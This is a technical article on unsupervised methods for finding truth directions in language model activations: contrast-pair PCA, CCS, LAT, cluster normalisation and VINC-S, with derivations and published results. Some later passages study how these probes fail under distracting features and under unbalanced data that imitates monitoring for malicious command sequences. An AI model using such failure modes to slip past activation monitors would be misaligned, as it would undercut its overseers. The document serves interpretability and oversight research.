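Var(s(Yes) − s(No)) = Var(s(Yes)) + Var(s(No)) − 2Cov(s(Yes), s(No))

This number is large when the scores spread widely and when a high score for one answer goes with a low score for the other. Mallen and colleagues therefore describe the method as finding a direction along which values have high variance and are negatively correlated between contradictory statements.

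Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the main method in Burns and colleagues' paper, looks for something similar by gradient descent. It uses the same pairs and subtracts the same means, then turns each score into a probability of being true, p = σ(v·a + b), where b is an adjustable constant. It chooses v and b to minimise the average over all pairs of two losses:

Consistency loss = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]²

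Confidence loss = min{p(Yes), p(No)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities in each pair sum to one, and the confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is 0. A probe can make either loss zero without learning anything. Giving every text a probability of 0.5 makes the consistency loss zero but the confidence loss 0.25. Giving every text a probability of 0 makes the confidence loss zero but the consistency loss 1. Both losses approach zero together only when one answer has a probability near 1 and the other near 0.

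To answer a question, the probe averages p(Yes) and 1 − p(No), which should be equal but may differ slightly. The result of training depends on the random starting point, so Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. PCA avoids this problem because it computes its solution directly.

The confidence loss does more than rule out the 0.5 solution. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed one loss at a time on five datasets where the full method scored between 87% and 100%. With a symmetric version of the confidence loss alone, average accuracy was between 81% and 100%. With the consistency loss alone, it was between 60% and 70%, and training the probe so that it could not settle on 0.5 for every input hardly helped.

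Schouten and Bloem argue that confident probabilities require large scores, which pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. On film reviews, probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. So CCS works partly because it favours high-variance directions, as PCA does.

### How the two methods compared on the same dataset

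Burns and colleagues tested both methods on ten datasets covering sentiment, topic, inference and question answering, using six models available in 2022. They took activations from the last token, mostly in the last layer, and averaged accuracy over about nine prompts per dataset. They found each direction on the training part of a dataset and tested it on the test part of the same dataset, so these figures do not measure transfer.

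| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Average without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers, calibrated | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| Contrast-pair PCA | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Bimodal search | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
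| Logistic regression, supervised | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

The average leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. "Calibrated" means that Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that half the model's answers fell on each side.

CCS beat contrast-pair PCA by 1.1 points on average, though PCA did better on RoBERTa. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of their averages at about 0.8 points at most, so the ranking is not very secure. Most of the accuracy of both methods seems to come from the contrast pairs and the subtraction of means, which they share. The supervised probe was more than 12 points ahead of either, so the activations contained a good deal of information that neither method recovered. Burns and colleagues scored the unsupervised methods using whichever sign gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so no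 score could fall below 50%.

The bimodal search addresses a weakness of PCA. A network can represent a feature with large or small numbers and behave identically if later layers rescale them, so high variance does not necessarily mean that a feature affects the model's behaviour. The search therefore looks for a direction in which the differences form two tight clusters. It minimises the variance within the clusters divided by the total variance, a ratio that does not depend on scale. The search made almost no difference to the average score, but on T0 it scored 79.0% against 65.3% for PCA.

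Schouten and Bloem's newer comparison used nine datasets and the middle layer of Llama-2-7b. When they read the answer token, contrast-pair PCA came within one point of the median CCS run on seven of the nine. When they read the full stop after it, PCA fell almost to chance on three datasets where CCS still did well:

| Accuracy at the full stop (%) | CCS, median run | First component | Best of the top five components |
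|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 92 | 56 | 94 (fourth) |
| Cities | 98 | 51 | 97 (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 53 | 92 (second) |

In all three cases, PCA isolated a truth direction but ranked it below another direction with more variance. A researcher with labels could pick the second or fourth component, but the ranking alone doesn't show which component to choose.

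## When tomography and principal components give the same direction

Linear artificial tomography (LAT) works on differences between activations, and plain PCA works on the activations themselves. Whether they return the same direction depends mostly on how the researcher forms the pairs. Let a and a′ be the two activations in a pair, both drawn from a dataset with covariance matrix C. Their difference has the covariance matrix

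Cov(a − a′) = 2C − S − Sᵀ

where S is the covariance between the two members of a pair. If the members share a feature, such as their subject, S is positive along that feature and the differences vary less in that direction. If the members tend to be opposites in some respect, S is negative there and the differences vary more. An ideal pairing for a truth probe would therefore match the two texts on everything except truth, and make one true and the other false.

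### Random pairs

LAT's default is to pair texts at random. The two members are then independent, so S is zero and

Cov(a − a′) = 2C

The covariance matrix of differences between random pairs is twice that of the activations, so it has the same eigenvectors. Without the normalising step, LAT with random pairs therefore estimates the same direction as plain PCA. Both methods also cancel whatever the template adds equally to every text, LAT by subtracting one text's activations from another's and PCA by subtracting the mean. If topic varies more than truth in the activations, it also varies more in the differences, and both methods return the topic direction.

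On a finite dataset the two directions will still differ somewhat, because n texts make only n/2 pairs. With bell-shaped data, halving the number of vectors makes the standard error of each estimated variance about 1.4 times as large. A researcher who used every possible pair would avoid this loss. If μ is the average of the n activations, then

Σᵢ﹤ⱼ (aᵢ − aⱼ)(aᵢ − aⱼ)ᵀ = n Σᵢ (aᵢ − μ)(aᵢ − μ)ᵀ

This holds exactly for any dataset, so the first component of all the pairwise differences is the first component of plain PCA.

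Zou and colleagues report that PCA on paired differences gave a better direction in their experiments. Random pairing alone can't explain such a gain, so it must come from normalising, from pairs whose members are more alike than those of random pairs, or from chance.

### What normalising does

Once the researcher divides each difference by its length, LAT with random pairs estimates a different matrix:

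K = E[(a − a′)(a − a′)ᵀ / ‖a − a′‖²]

Statisticians call K the multivariate Kendall's tau matrix. The ordinary Kendall's tau measures how consistently two quantities rise and fall together across pairs of observations, using only the sign of each difference. Dividing a difference vector by its length is the equivalent in many dimensions, because it keeps only the direction.

In *ECA*, Han and Liu (2013) propose the first eigenvector of K as a robust substitute for the first principal component when extreme values are common. They estimate K by averaging over every pair of observations, whereas LAT uses each text in only one pair. LAT also subtracts the average difference, which is close to zero when there are many random pairs. Apart from that subtraction, LAT's matrix is the same average taken over fewer pairs.

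Han and Liu state that K has the same eigenvectors as C, in the same order, if the data have an elliptical distribution. Such data take the form

a = μ + ξAu

Here u is a random direction, with all directions equally likely, A is a fixed matrix that stretches and rotates it, and ξ is a random size that does not depend on u. The bell-shaped normal distribution is one example, and others have many more extreme values. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (Feng, 2026) covers the Kendall's tau matrix under the same assumption and tests of whether a dataset satisfies it.

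The order of the eigenvectors stays the same, but the gaps between their eigenvalues shrink. In two dimensions, if C has eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂, the first eigenvalue of K is

√λ₁ / (√λ₁ + √λ₂)

With variances of 9 and 1, the first component accounts for 90% of the total before normalising and 75% afterwards, so sampling noise can then more easily change which direction ranks first.

The effect weakens when the variance is spread over many directions. Differences between random texts then have nearly the same length, so dividing by the length is almost the same as dividing by a constant. Han and Liu show that each eigenvalue of K is then roughly the matching eigenvalue of C divided by the total variance. The activations that Ying and colleagues studied have far fewer effective dimensions than coordinates, so for language models the approximation is less accurate than you would expect from the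 number of coordinates.

Han and Liu also bound the sampling error. If θ is the angle between the estimated first eigenvector and the correct one, then with probability of at least 1 − α

sin θ ≤ [2λ₁/(λ₁ − λ₂)] · √[16(r + 1)(log d + log(1/α)) / 3n]

In this formula, λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues of K, r is 1/λ₁, d is the number of coordinates, and n is the number of observations. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, a probability of 95%, and eigenvalues λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.05, the right-hand side drops below 1 only when n passes about 10,600. With fewer observations, the bound rules nothing out, because a sine never exceeds 1. Typical LAT scans use at most 128 pairs, or 256 texts.

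The bound is a worst case, so small scans may still work, but the eigenvectors are guaranteed to match only with unlimited data. Two scans of a few dozen texts could disagree with each other, and with plain PCA, even if the activations were perfectly elliptical.

### Two groups are not elliptical

An elliptical distribution has a single centre. If the activations of true and false statements form two separate groups, their distribution has two centres, so Han and Liu's result does not apply. The first eigenvectors of K and C can then differ.

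In a small example, each activation has two coordinates. The first is 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, with no noise. The second reflects topic and is normally distributed with a variance of 1. Half the statements are true, so the first coordinate has a variance of 4. This is larger than the topic variance, so plain PCA returns the truth direction.

With random pairs, half the differences come from two statements with the same truth value. These differences lie entirely along topic, and normalising scales each one to length 1, however small it was. The other half contain the truth gap of 4 and some topic, so after normalising, truth accounts for most but not all of their squared length. Truth therefore accounts for less than half of the total squared length, about 45% against 55% for topic, so LAT returns the topic direction.

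This reversal requires the unwanted variation to be concentrated in one direction. If the same-truth pairs differed about equally in ten unrelated ways, each of those directions would account for only a small share of the variation, and the truth direction would easily account for the most. Real activations are somewhere between these cases, and neither method has a general advantage with random pairs.

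Normalising can also help. Suppose an unrelated feature shifts 5% of the texts by 20 along one axis, half upwards and half downwards, and leaves the rest at zero. Its variance is 0.05 × 400 = 20. If truth has a variance of 1.5, plain PCA will return the unrelated feature, even though 95% of the texts don't have it.

In LAT, only 9.75% of random pairs contain at least one of these texts. After normalising, each pair adds at most 1 to the total, so the outlying feature's share cannot exceed 9.75%. The other pairs contribute more than 90% of the total, all of it along other directions. If there are nine or fewer of these directions, at least one must have a larger share than the outlying feature. The first component could still be topic, because normalising limits the effect of rare, very large differences but does not favour truth over a feature that varies in every text.

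### Pairs of answers to one question

Pairing answers to the same question removes topic more reliably. With two answers per question, let d be the difference between their activations, taken in random order. The average of d is zero, so its covariance matrix is E[ddᵀ]. Grouped PCA, which subtracts the average activation for each question, uses E[ddᵀ]/4. The two matrices differ only by a factor of 4, so they have the same first component. LAT with these shuffled pairs is therefore grouped PCA with an added normalising step.

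The result extends to questions with k answers. If the researcher picks two different answers at random from each question and calls grouped PCA's matrix G, then

E[ddᵀ] = [2k/(k − 1)] G

so the first component is again the same. If some questions have more answers than others, the factor changes from question to question and the two methods weight the questions slightly differently.

Two answers to the same question are also more likely to differ in truth than two answers picked at random. If each question has four answers and one is correct, half of the same-question pairs differ, compared with three in eight random pairs. If each question has one true and one false answer, every same-question pair differs.

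In the following example, half of the answers are true, and the activations are not normalised. Each activation has a truth coordinate and a topic coordinate. The truth coordinate averages 1 for true answers and −1 for false ones, with a noise variance of 0.5. The topic coordinate has a variance of 4, of which 3.4 is shared by both answers to a question and 0.6 is independent for each answer.

For random pairs, both variances double, to 2 × (1 + 0.5) = 3 for truth and 2 × 4 = 8 for topic. For pairs within a question, the truth gap is always 2 or −2, which gives a variance of 4, and the noise adds 2 × 0.5 = 1, for a total of 5. The shared part of topic cancels, leaving a topic variance of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

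| Vectors given to PCA | Variance along truth | Variance along topic | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations (plain PCA) | 1.5 | 4 | Topic |
| Random pairs | 3 | 8 | Topic |
| Activations minus question average (grouped PCA) | 1.25 | 0.3 | Truth |
| Same question, random order | 5 | 1.2 | Truth |
| Same question, always true minus false | 1 | 1.2 | Topic |

The first two rows have the same ratio, as do the third and fourth. Normalising would not change the leading component in the second or fourth row. The activations are the same in every row, and the pairing only determines whether PCA's leading component is the truth direction.

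The example assumes that answer wording changes from question to question. With fixed answer words such as "Yes" and "No", the direction found could reflect the difference between those words instead of truth, as in grouped PCA.

### Why the order within a pair matters

The last row of the table uses the same pairs as the row above, but the researcher always subtracts the false answer from the true one, so the truth gap is 2 in every pair. PCA begins by subtracting the average difference, which also contains a gap of 2, and this removes the gap. Only noise with a variance of 1 remains along the truth direction, so the first principal component is the topic direction, which has a variance of 1.2.

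The loss comes from subtracting the average, which removes anything that has the same sign in every pair. This is useful in contrast-pair PCA, where it removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", but when pairs are ordered by truth, it removes the difference between true and false that the researcher wants to find.

The last row describes a mistake that is easy to make. When labels are available, Zou and colleagues recommend pairing a positive text with a negative one, and a researcher might naturally put the positive one first every time. Even without labels, a dataset may list the correct answer before the wrong one. Randomizing the order within each pair prevents the problem and doesn't require labels.

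Zou and colleagues observed that shuffling the pairs before subtracting increased the share of variance that their PCA directions captured. If shuffling means changing the order within pairs, the example explains this result. With a fixed order, the first component captures 1.2 of the total variance of 2.2, or 55%. After shuffling, it captures 5 of 6.2, or 81%.

A modest amount of shuffling goes a long way. If the true answer comes first in a share q of the pairs, the variance along truth is

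16q(1 − q) + 1

Reversing one pair in ten raises it from 1 to 2.44, twice the variance along topic.

Random order can still fail when there are very few pairs. If each of five pairs contains one true and one false text, the chance that all five are in the same order is 1 in 16. Subtracting the average then removes the whole truth gap. Zou and colleagues attribute their occasional very poor runs to superficial features in the sample, but an unlucky order would also produce poor runs, so it may be part of the explanation. With 128 pairs, the chance of such an order is negligible.

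In their method for honesty, Zou and colleagues reverse every second difference instead of choosing at random which to reverse. With five differences, three are in one order and two in the other, and 96% of the variance from the gap remains.

If pairs are always subtracted in the same order and the truth gap dominates each difference, the normalised differences all point in nearly the same direction. Subtracting their average then removes most of what they have in common, so normalising doesn't correct for the fixed order.

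### The relation to difference in means

A researcher who knows which member of each pair is true can simply average the differences d. If each difference is taken as true minus false, this average is δ, the difference in means. PCA on the same differences first subtracts δ, then finds the direction of greatest variance in what is left.

Leaving out the subtraction also works. The matrix of the uncentred differences is

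E[ddᵀ] = δδᵀ + N

where N is the covariance of everything else that differs within a pair. This matrix is the same for ordered and shuffled pairs, because reversing d does not change ddᵀ. Its first eigenvector points along δ if δ is itself an eigenvector of N and no other direction has more variance in total. When both conditions hold, an unsupervised method and difference in means agree apart from the sign.

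When noise along truth is correlated with noise along topic, they separate. Keep the earlier numbers, with δ = (2, 0), noise variances of 1 and 1.2, and add a covariance of 0.8. The matrix becomes

E[ddᵀ] = [5, 0.8; 0.8, 1.2]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Its first eigenvector is tilted about 11 degrees from truth, towards the correlated noise. Difference in means stays on the truth axis. Linear discriminant analysis, which corrects for the noise, would tilt about 34 degrees to the other side if it used the same noise covariance. PCA moves towards correlated noise because the noise adds variance, and linear discriminant analysis moves away because the noise makes classification harder.

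There is no particular reason to expect either tilt to help on a target dataset with a different pattern of noise. Same-question pairing makes N smaller and so reduces PCA's tilt. This is a second reason to prefer it to random pairing, even when truth would be the first principal component with random pairing too.

### Measured differences

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on a large benchmark for detecting concepts in text and for steering (changing a model's outputs), using two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. On concept detection, the mean AUROC was 0.712 for LAT, 0.652 for PCA and 0.942 for difference in means. Truth was not one of the concepts, so these scores do not show how well any of the three would work as a truth probe.

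The larger gap, where difference in means beat LAT by 0.23, is easier to interpret. A benchmark with many concepts is hard for methods that rank directions by variance, because there is no particular reason to expect a given concept to be the largest source of variation in a collection of texts. Difference in means uses labels to find its direction, so it only needs the two groups to have different averages.

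LAT's lead of 0.06 over PCA is harder to explain. If both methods received the same texts and LAT paired them at random, only normalising and sampling error could make their results differ. The comparison also requires some texts without the concept. If a researcher runs PCA only on texts that contain the concept, the covariance matrix doesn't capture the difference between texts with and without it, so the first component has to reflect something else. LAT on a mixed set of texts would then have an advantage that comes from the data rather than from taking differences.

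The sign of a direction also matters, because reversing it turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1. If a method found axes with an AUROC of 0.9 for every concept but pointed a quarter of them the wrong way, it would average 0.7. A method that found mediocre axes but set every sign correctly could have the same average. An unsupervised method's mean AUROC therefore depends on both the axes and the choice of signs, so a difference of 0.06 between two such methods is weak evidence about which found better axes.

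*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) makes a comparison more closely related to truth. It tests LAT against supervised probes, but not plain PCA, on detecting hallucinations, meaning content that a language model has made up. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, using the best single layer. HaluEval and FAVA are collections of texts labelled for hallucinations. The middle column shows how directions learned on HaluEval's question-answering examples performed on its general examples.

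| Accuracy (%) | HaluEval, question answering | HaluEval, general | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 77.3 | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Linear regression, supervised | 92.0 | 78.6 | 62.6 |
| Logistic regression, supervised | 92.8 | 71.0 | 57.8 |

On the question-answering examples, LAT was about 15 points behind the supervised probes, so its first component was related to hallucination but was far from the best direction. On FAVA, LAT's accuracy was 54.5%, about the same as the 54.3% the model scored when prompted to judge the texts itself. The model got that score without correctly identifying a single hallucination, so LAT's accuracy is not evidence that it found a useful direction.

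In the middle column, LAT was more accurate than both supervised probes, probably in part because of thresholds. Beaglehole and colleagues also report F1, which is high only when a detector finds most of the hallucinations and raises few false alarms. On the general examples, F1 was 0.244 for logistic regression, 0.617 for linear regression and 0.629 for LAT. An accuracy of 71% with such a low F1 means that logistic regression missed most of the hallucinations, which would happen if its threshold no longer suited the new texts. Its direction may have been better than its accuracy suggests. LAT was only 1.5 points more accurate than linear regression, and their F1 scores were close.

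## When the leading component is not truth

When another feature varies more than truth, a principal component method finds that feature instead, even where a supervised probe would find truth. Burns and colleagues argued that few features besides truth would satisfy the consistency condition behind contrast-consistent search (CCS), which would make CCS less vulnerable to this problem than contrast-pair PCA. In later tests, both methods often picked out the most prominent feature, whatever it was.

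### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the CCS loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the CCS loss does not favour truth. Suppose a probe only checks whether a question mentions an animal. If the question does, the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0. Otherwise it does the reverse. The two probabilities always sum to one and one of them is zero, so both parts of the loss are zero and no probe can do better. Yet this probe answers "Yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?", so it gets the second question wrong. The same construction works for any feature that splits the questions into two groups.

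Their second proof starts from a probe whose loss is not zero. For any question, replacing each probability in the pair with 1 minus its value leaves the consistency loss unchanged, because the new sum differs from 1 by the same amount as before. The confidence loss also stays the same if it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, as the corrected version does. A researcher could therefore reverse the probe's answers to any chosen set of questions without changing the loss.

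The proofs apply to probes that can compute any function, which a linear probe can't do. Whether some direction scores "Yes" high on animal questions and low on all others depends on the model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, so the practical case against CCS rests on their experiments.

### An inserted word

The first experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Each review appeared in two prompts, one labelling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative", and these formed a contrast pair. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the rest. Both prompts in a pair got the same word, and the word carried no information about the review.

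Without the extra words, contrast-pair PCA and CCS both classified sentiment well. With the words added, contrast-pair PCA fell to chance on sentiment and instead separated "Banana" pairs from "Shed" pairs with high accuracy. CCS's results depended on its random starting point, and a substantial number of its 50 runs separated the pairs perfectly by inserted word.

The test is harsh because the methods read the last token, which now belonged to the inserted word. The effect also varied by dataset and model. On a topic-classification dataset, Chinchilla's leading component still corresponded to the right answer and the second to the inserted word, so contrast-pair PCA still did well. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was more resistant to the inserted word.

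Since both texts in a pair end in the same word, the word ought to cancel when the researcher subtracts one activation from the other. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why it doesn't. A model can represent a combination of features, such as "positive" followed by "Banana", along a direction of its own. The gap between the two answer words then depends on which word follows them. Call this gap g₁ in the "Banana" pairs and g₂ in the "Shed" pairs, and let δ again be the truth gap. If noise is ignored, the difference within a pair is

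d = g₁ ± δ for "Banana"

d = g₂ ± δ for "Shed"

Contrast-pair PCA subtracts the overall average, (g₁ + g₂)/2, and leaves

d − m = (g₁ − g₂)/2 ± δ for "Banana"

d − m = −(g₁ − g₂)/2 ± δ for "Shed"

Suppose g₁ − g₂ has length 10, δ has length 4, and the two are at right angles. The variance is 25 along the inserted word's direction and 16 along the truth direction, so the first component separates "Banana" from "Shed". In general, the first component separates the inserted words when their effect on the answer gap, g₁ − g₂, is more than twice as long as the truth gap, δ.

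### A stated opinion

Examples in real datasets don't end in random words, so Farquhar and colleagues tried a more natural prompt. They described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and inserted her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. They then asked what the model thought and ended the prompt with one of the two answers.

Contrast-pair PCA and CCS both predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly, and this time CCS did so consistently across its random starts. The effect appeared after one mention of Alice's view in Chinchilla and in T5-11B, an older Google model, but only after several in T5-FLAN-XXL.

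Farquhar and colleagues note that the direction could simply detect whether the answer at the end of the prompt repeats the word Alice used. That explanation fits the results equally well and doesn't require the model to represent anyone's beliefs. Either way, the direction would be useless as a truth probe.

Laurito and colleagues found a weaker effect when they repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B. Contrast-pair PCA still reached 68% on sentiment, and only a few CCS runs followed Alice. They also failed to reproduce the results of a third experiment, in which examples in the prompt showed Alice deliberately misclassifying companies. In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs had adopted her errors, though contrast-pair PCA mostly had not. Laurito and colleagues suspect that the smaller models represent her bias less clearly.

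In the original experiments, logistic regression did well throughout, which suggests that the right answers were still in the activations. But Farquhar and colleagues measured its accuracy on its own training data, where a probe with thousands of parameters can score well by fitting noise. Laurito and colleagues held back 30% of their data for testing, and their supervised probe reached 94% accuracy with random words in the prompts.

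### Normalising within clusters

Based on their explanation, Laurito and colleagues propose cluster normalisation as a fix. Because the answer gap may be g₁ in one group of pairs and g₂ in another, the method subtracts a separate average from each group. In the example above, this removes all 25 units of variance along the inserted word and keeps the 16 along truth.

The researcher doesn't know the groups in advance, so the method looks for them in the average of each pair's two activations. Write s for everything the two texts share, including the inserted word:

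a(positive) = s + g/2 ± δ/2

a(negative) = s − g/2 ∓ δ/2

Their average is s, because one text is true and the other false, so the truth terms cancel. A clustering algorithm sorts these averages into groups, without the number of groups being set in advance. Within each group, the researcher subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, separately for the "positive" and "negative" texts, before running contrast-pair PCA or CCS. Laurito and colleagues used the clusters only to find the direction. They tested it with ordinary normalisation, since pairs from a new dataset might not belong to any of the old clusters.

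| Accuracy on film reviews, Mistral-7B (%) | Random word | Stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-pair PCA | 51 | 68 |
| Contrast-pair PCA with clusters | 81 | 69 |
| CCS | 53 | 56 |
| CCS with clusters | 77 | 77 |
| Logistic regression, supervised | 94 | 85 |

Clustering rescued both methods from the random words. With the stated opinion it helped CCS a great deal and contrast-pair PCA hardly at all.

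The method could remove the truth signal on other datasets, because the average of a pair includes any information in the question about its answer. Both texts in a pair include the review, so clusters could form around the sentiment of the reviews. In a cluster of positive reviews, "positive" is always the right answer, so subtracting the cluster's mean would remove the truth signal along with the distraction. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the averages contain no information about the answer, and say that this seems to hold in practice.

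Clustering also can't help when the prompt makes truth less prominent. On a set of claims that includes many common misconceptions, contrast-pair PCA scored 66% with a plain prompt and 79% with one instructing the model to interpret each claim literally. Clustering changed neither figure. The supervised probe scored 81% with both prompts, so the answers were equally available and only the unsupervised methods depended on the wording. Farquhar and colleagues had found similar sensitivity on TruthfulQA, and they object that the theory gives no basis for choosing a prompt.

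### Invariance across paraphrases

A statement keeps its truth value when someone rewords it, while many distracting features change. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, used this idea in a method called VINC-S. The letters stand for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. The researcher writes several paraphrases of each statement and of its negation, then looks for the direction v of length 1 that maximises

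αV − βP − γN + σS

V is the variance of the scores after averaging over paraphrases. P is the variance among paraphrases of the same statement. N is twice the covariance between the scores of statements and those of their negations. S measures the gap between labelled true and false examples. The researcher chooses the four weights. Each term is a quadratic function of v, so the solution is the leading eigenvector of a single matrix and doesn't depend on a random start.

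VINC-S reduces to contrast-pair PCA on the averaged activations when α and γ are equal and the other weights are zero, and to the difference in means when only σ is nonzero.

The team tested VINC-S on models that Mallen and colleagues had trained to make systematic errors in some contexts. They found directions on easy questions in truthful contexts and tested them on hard questions in untruthful contexts. Averaged over all layers, the AUROC was 0.648 for VINC-S with the best settings, 0.630 for difference in means and 0.611 for contrast-pair PCA. The team describes the project's empirical side as largely unsuccessful.

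The best settings all gave positive weight to variance and none to negation, though the differences in score were small. The team had suspected that variance was an unprincipled criterion, but found that it mattered more than consistency. The test was somewhat unfair to methods that use contrast pairs, because they read activations at an answer token, a position that did not match how the models had been trained.

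Paraphrasing can only rule out features that change with the wording. It might rule out punctuation or verb tense, but a left-wing claim remains left-wing when reworded, so paraphrasing would not distinguish political leaning from truth.

### How well random directions do

A high score on a standard dataset can also overstate what an unsupervised method has found. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, found that untrained CCS probes, whose directions were random, averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. The usual scoring reverses every probe that falls below 50%, which raises the average, but it would not reach 75% unless the activations also varied a great deal with truth.

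A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Let r² be the variance that truth contributes to the differences within pairs, divided by all their other variance. If the other variance is bell-shaped and spread over many directions, a random direction has an average accuracy of about

1/2 + arctan(r)/π

This gives 75% when truth accounts for half the total variance, 60% for a tenth, and 53% for a hundredth. So if random directions reach 75% on a dataset, truth probably dominates the variance, and contrast-pair PCA could hardly fail there.

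Burns, replying to the post, agreed that future work should compare probes with random directions. But he disagreed with Roger that the advantage of CCS over them was not huge, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors fivefold. He also doubted that random directions do this well on most models and datasets. Roger had used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, and one of his two models, UnifiedQA, had been trained specifically to answer questions. Burns's doubt seems reasonable and is consistent with the calculation, in which the accuracy of random directions drops quickly as truth's share of the variance falls.

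Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. He concluded that there are many truth-like directions and that picking out the model's beliefs could be hard. Burns replied that two well-separated clusters can be divided in many ways, and that the 20 probes might all make the same predictions. Either way, directions that make the same predictions on one dataset may make different predictions on another, and accuracy on the source dataset can't show which of them will transfer.

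### Three harder tests

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual datasets make unsupervised methods look better than they are. In those datasets, truth is the most prominent feature, half the examples are true, and every question has an answer the model could have learned. The 2026 study removes these advantages one at a time.

It compares contrast-pair PCA and CCS with several alternatives. One is easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a supervised probe on simple number comparisons and then uses it to score the harder task. Another is bootstrapped prompting, which has the model label some examples and then includes those labels in later prompts. Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a model trained only to predict text.

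The first challenge is a competing feature uncorrelated with the right answer. For school mathematics problems, each prompt showed the model one correct and one incorrect solution and made one of the two, chosen at random, stand out. For political statements and online comments, the competing feature was already in the data, and only the wording of the prompt indicated which feature to look for.

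| Task | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the correct solution | A professor agrees with one solution | Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy |
| Pick the correct solution | Extra punctuation in one solution | Most stayed within 5 points |
| Pick the correct solution | One solution in the past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Judge whether a political statement is factual | Political leaning | All methods except ensembles of PCA components tracked leaning more closely |
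| Judge whether a comment is sexually explicit | Toxicity | All methods except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as closely or more so |

Prompting the model directly also failed on the political statements, as the probes did. This may be partly because the statements are hard to judge. A small model may lack the information to judge whether a politician's claim about taxes was accurate, but the wording usually shows which side the politician is on.

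Cluster normalisation did not appreciably help contrast-pair PCA or CCS with the professor's opinion. One possible reason is that the professor names a numerical answer, which differs from problem to problem. The relevant feature is whether that number matches the first solution or the second, and pairs that are alike in this respect need not have similar average activations, so they may not form a cluster.

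The second challenge is an unbalanced training set. The researchers took sequences of ten computer commands, some of which ended by running malware, and found directions on training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. The unbalanced sets imitate monitoring, where nearly all examples are harmless. With 99% or 100% safe examples, no method that learned from the training set exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. Contrast-pair PCA could be expected to perform poorly, since it loses most of its truth signal on such sets.

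Even the balanced set was difficult. With the 8-billion-parameter model, CCS reached 0.75 on it. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to prominent features such as text length.

The easy-to-hard probe was not trained on the command sequences, so their balance could not affect it. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with the smaller one. The transfer from "larger than" statements to malware detection is impressive, though it needed labels and depended heavily on the model. Some of the transfer may also reflect how the researchers built the data. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a direction that responded to clumsy commands would have had an advantage.

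The third challenge mixes mathematics with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect. A good probe should give the opinions scores near the middle. The researchers measured how much of the total variance in scores came from variation among the mathematical solutions, weighting both kinds of text equally. This share would be 100% if every opinion scored exactly at the average of the mathematical solutions, and 50% if the two sets of scores had identical distributions.

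Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC above 0.8, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a share of 60%. CCS largely separated the mathematics from the politics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct. Contrast-pair PCA has no built-in protection against this problem, because it maximizes variance and its objective does not favor placing unanswerable questions near zero.

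### How far combining methods helped

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of improving the results. One was to combine an unsupervised method with labels from an easy task. They hoped the unsupervised method would find the prominent features and the labels would rule out the wrong ones. In the simplest version, they trained a single probe to jointly minimise the CCS loss on the hard task and a supervised loss on number comparisons.

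The other is ensembling, which adds up the scores of 128 or 256 directions, either random ones or the leading principal components. Even if the first component is political leaning, truth may be somewhere among the rest. One version needs no labels and reverses any direction that disagrees with the running total on most examples. Another, which draws on both ideas, weights each direction by its AUROC on the number comparisons:

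weight ∝ exp[(AUROC − 0.5)/0.1]

This weighting is a fairly weak filter. Suppose one of 128 components has an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task and the other 127 are at chance. The good component gets a weight of about 55 and each of the others gets 1, so the good component has only 30% of the total weight. A component that separates true from false but points the wrong way, with an AUROC of 0.1, gets almost no weight, although reversing it would make it as useful as the good component.

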